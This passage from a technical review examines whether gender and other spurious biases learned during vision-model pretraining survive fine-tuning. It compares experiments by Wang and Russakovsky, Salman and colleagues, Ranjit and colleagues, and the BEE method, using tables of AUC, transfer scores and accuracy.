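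Networks were more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the target data, and when the attribute was harder to detect than gender. Both associations were statistically significant, but Wang and Russakovsky estimated them from only 22 observations. More target data usually reduced the inherited bias. The gender and control networks became equally biased with about 512 target images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

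A larger dataset doesn't help if the bias still helps the network make predictions on it. In a version of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) where the objects strongly predicted gender, increasing the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the gap between a source model trained on gender and a control. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the network kept learning the correlation because it was so useful in this dataset.

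They next tried to correct biases by changing the target data. Their correlation level is the share of images with an attribute that show women:

$$\text{correlation level}=\frac{N(\text{women with the attribute})}{N(\text{women with the attribute})+N(\text{men with the attribute})}$$

A level of 50% means that the attribute is equally common among men and women in the gender-balanced datasets. The researchers first set the level for eye bags and chairs at 20%, then raised it in the fine-tuning data but kept it at 20% in the test data. MoCo is a self-supervised source network, and Places is a network trained to recognise scenes.

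| Task, source and method | Correlation level | AUC | FPR, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye bags, MoCo, different images | 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| Same | 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| Same | 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Eye bags, MoCo, reweighted images | 20% | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| Same | 30% | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| Same | 40% | 0.86 | −0.17 |
| Chairs, Places, different images | 20% | 0.84 | −0.024 |
| Same | 40% | 0.84 | −0.002 |

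With 1,024 images, changing the level by 10 points removed about two fifths of the gap for eye bags with no loss of AUC, and changing it by 20 points removed nearly all of the gap but lowered AUC by 0.03. Reweighting the existing images takes fewer resources than collecting new ones, but it helped less. With only 128 images, larger changes were necessary.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from losing gender as a cue rather than from a weaker core feature. Gender still predicts eye bags in the test data, so a network that stops using it could have a lower AUC even if it recognised eye bags just as well.

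### Whether the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute Salman and colleagues' more pessimistic conclusion to frozen layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where full fine-tuning with squares added at random removed the bias, but not the CelebA experiment, where the bias survived full fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced faces. Wang and Russakovsky's gender and control networks became equally biased on eye bags with fewer than half as many faces.

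The two studies also differed in an important way in their source tasks. Salman and colleagues' source model had already learned to judge age, partly from gender, and was then fine-tuned on the same task. It probably made few errors on the new faces, and fine-tuning relies on errors to correct a model. Wang and Russakovsky's source model had learned to judge gender and then had to learn a new task. The training settings differed too, and Wang and Russakovsky searched for good settings.

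Wang and Russakovsky used their gender-trained source to show that bias is inherited, but they tested the correction of spurious correlations on public models and a network trained from scratch. The target data in those tests was also biased (80% of the people with eye bags were men), so an unknown part of the initial gap of −0.46 came from that data. The results are good evidence that changing the target data reduces the total bias, but they don't show how much of an inherited bias it removes.

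The two sets of results are compatible. A bias is hardest to remove when the target data never contain the cue. When the cue is present, changing the mix of target images usually helps, but even perfect balance may not be enough if the source model was strongly biased and learned the same task. Shifting the mix past balance might work better, though neither paper tested that on a source model with a planted spurious correlation.

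Other attempts to correct a learned bias have had mixed results. *SWiFT* (2025) found that fully fine-tuning on reweighted data gave inconsistent results when a network had already learned a strong correlation. *Reducing Bias in Pre-Trained Models by Tuning While Penalizing* proposes tuning a copy of the network while discouraging large changes, and claims that this can correct a known bias with very few examples, or in extreme cases just one. For language models, Steed, Panda and colleagues found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that reducing bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce it afterwards, and that the fine-tuning data better explained the disparities after fine-tuning. But simple changes to how often terms appeared together in the fine-tuning data were ineffective in pretrained models, so Wang and Russakovsky's remedy may not carry over to text.

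### Gender associations in public models

Experiments that plant a bias cover few kinds of pretraining. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared six public models, including CLIP, without planting a bias. They measured the similarity between the features of two sets of images, such as cars alone and cars with women.

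To measure how much of this pattern survived fine-tuning, they ranked the pairs of image sets by similarity before and after. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the two rankings. For $n$ pairs without ties, where $d_i$ is the change in the rank of pair $i$, it equals

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A score of 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged. In the table, a positive association means images of men lie closer to cars and images of women closer to fashion items. The last two columns compare each model before and after fine-tuning on Open Images, which is much larger than COCO.

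| Model and pretraining | Transfer score, COCO | Transfer score, Open Images | Association before | Association after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.067 | 0.343 | 0.193 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-50, supervised, ImageNet-1k | 0.867 | 0.545 | 0.107 | 0.372 |
| BiT ResNet-50, supervised, ImageNet-21k | 0.800 | 0.748 | 0.519 | 0.996 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.867 | 0.650 | 0.961 | 0.763 |
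| ResNet-50, SimCLR, ImageNet-1k | 0.817 | 0.671 | 0.129 | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo, ImageNet-1k | 0.367 | 0.266 | 0.446 | 0.427 |

CLIP and BiT had the strongest associations both before and after fine-tuning. In the supervised ResNet-50 and SimCLR, the association was weak and within the range of chance before fine-tuning but clear afterwards, so these models seem to have learned it from Open Images. Every model except the ResNet-18 had lower transfer scores on Open Images than on COCO. Ranjit and colleagues interpret this as a sign that larger target datasets replace more of the original associations, although the two scores also come from different test images.

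They conclude that supervised models trained on large datasets keep their biases more than self-supervised ones do, but the evidence for a difference between objectives is weak. On COCO, SimCLR scored slightly higher than BiT, and only MoCo was clearly lower. The reported scores are consistent with a ranking of nine pairs, where swapping two adjacent pairs changes the score by 0.017, so a few swaps would reorder most of the models.

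A high transfer score doesn't necessarily indicate bias either. A network with no gender associations would score 1 if fine-tuning didn't change its features. BiT's association between men and cars nearly doubled on Open Images, but the score only reflects the order of the pairs, which stayed much the same.

### Cues that recur across backbones

ImageNet probably contains many more biases than those involving tennis balls and fences, and they matter for anyone who starts from a network trained on it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduced BEE, a method that searches for these biases. BEE trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, starting each class's weights at the text embedding of the class name. During training, the weights move towards whatever predicts the class, including spurious cues.

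BEE then compares the trained weights with the text embeddings of concepts that don't describe any class. For class $k$ with trained weights $w_k$ and a concept with embedding $v$, the score is

$$s_k(v)=w_k^\top v-\min_{j}\,w_j^\top v$$

A high score means the concept favours class $k$ much more than it favours some other class. One high-scoring concept for "fire truck" was firefighters. The method needs no misclassified images, so it can find a cue even when the data contain no counterexamples.

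Păduraru and colleagues tested three of these cues on generated images, with 1,000 images for each prompt. A CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised every peafowl shown alone. When firefighters stood beside the bird, it recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the images and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks, although none contained a truck. Accuracy on the same images also fell for networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP, from 100% to 30.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 100% to 55.9% for a ViT-L/16.

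The fine-tuned CLIP predicted "fire truck" so often that the extra figures cannot merely have made the bird harder to recognise. For the other networks, the comparison shows only how much accuracy fell, so a smaller or partly hidden bird could explain some of the drop.

Păduraru and colleagues report that the cues persist through full fine-tuning with ImageNet as the target data. They attribute the cues more to ImageNet than to CLIP's pretraining, because the same cues affect networks that never used CLIP, but they acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two sources. Their results therefore don't show that CLIP passed on a bias. The results also suggest that networks pretrained on ImageNet share biases that a later target dataset might never correct, because few datasets contain the necessary images, such as firefighters beside peafowl.

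Naming a spurious cue can help reduce a classifier's reliance on it, even without counterexamples. On a version of Waterbirds without minority images, Păduraru and colleagues penalised a linear classifier when BEE's concepts favoured one class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% with random concepts. On CelebA it barely rose, from 9.6% to 10.4%.

### An extra cue or a missing core feature

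Biased pretraining data can give a fine-tuned network a feature direction that responds to the spurious cue, or it can fail to provide the core feature. A readout trained on balanced data can usually correct for the added direction but not for the missing core feature.

Nearly all of the experiments above measure the response to a cue. In the yellow-square experiment, the source still had to recognise dogs without squares and tell 118 dog classes apart, so its training still rewarded learning the core features. In the experiment with people and dogs, a source that could separate dogs from cats by detecting people may have learned less about the animals, but measuring its sensitivity to people doesn't show whether it did. A cat-versus-dog readout on photographs without people, fitted to both the biased and clean sources, would measure any difference in what they learned about the animals.

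Wang and Russakovsky come closest to testing the effect of a missing feature. They defined classes with two different appearances, such as "light hair" for both blond and brown hair. One pretrained model learned only the first appearance and another only the second. They then fine-tuned both models on the combined class, with equal numbers of each appearance, and compared the two models' AUC on the second appearance.

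Averaged over 12 pairs of attributes, the source that had never learned the second appearance scored 0.124 lower than the other source with 128 target images and 0.036 lower with 1,024. The core feature was therefore harder to learn when pretraining had left it out, but a fairly small target dataset closed most of the gap. Raising the share of positive examples with the second appearance from 10% to 30% let the disadvantaged source match the other source's score at 10% in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images and in 8 with 1,024.

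A similar effect appeared with household objects from around the world. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection, a network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4% on a geographically diverse test. A network pretrained on more diverse photographs scored 13.1%. Doubling the share of diverse fine-tuning images to 20% raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. These scores are very low, especially since an answer counted as correct if the right object was among the network's first five guesses. The two networks were also pretrained on different datasets, so they are less well matched than the pairs in the facial experiments.

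These experiments leave a feature out of pretraining altogether, so they don't test whether a shortcut can prevent a network from learning a feature that is present in its pretraining images. Stojnić and colleagues' camera experiment suggests that it might, because the network trained on the strongest association between topic and camera was the worst at recognising ImageNet classes. But they didn't fine-tune the networks to find out whether the loss would last. *SWiFT* offers indirect evidence. In its experiments, retraining only the last layer generally worked better than full fine-tuning, but it gave a poor AUC in some cases. The paper attributes these cases to core features that the backbone had not captured well or had mixed with the biased ones.

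### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full design, with a planted bias, a matching model pretrained without it and a separate target task, on a large caption-trained or self-supervised model. Pretraining such a model twice would be expensive, so recent work mostly examines existing ones. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) trained models on several CLIP backbones and tested whether social biases measured before and after that training were correlated. This approach tests models that engineers use, but public CLIP backbones can differ in data and size as well as bias, so a correlation couldn't show that the earlier bias caused the later one.

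*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tracked an attention head in a ViT pretrained on ImageNet. The head responds to the writing in the corners of chest X-rays. It did so on 61.5% of the test images before fine-tuning on X-rays and on 62.5% afterwards, including 121 of the 123 images affected at first. The writing also predicts disease in the target data, because hospitals differ both in how they annotate scans and in how many of their patients are ill. Fine-tuning therefore favoured keeping or strengthening the behaviour. Fine-tuning the same ViT on scans with the writing removed, or with its style unrelated to disease, would show how much of the behaviour persists when it doesn't help predict disease.
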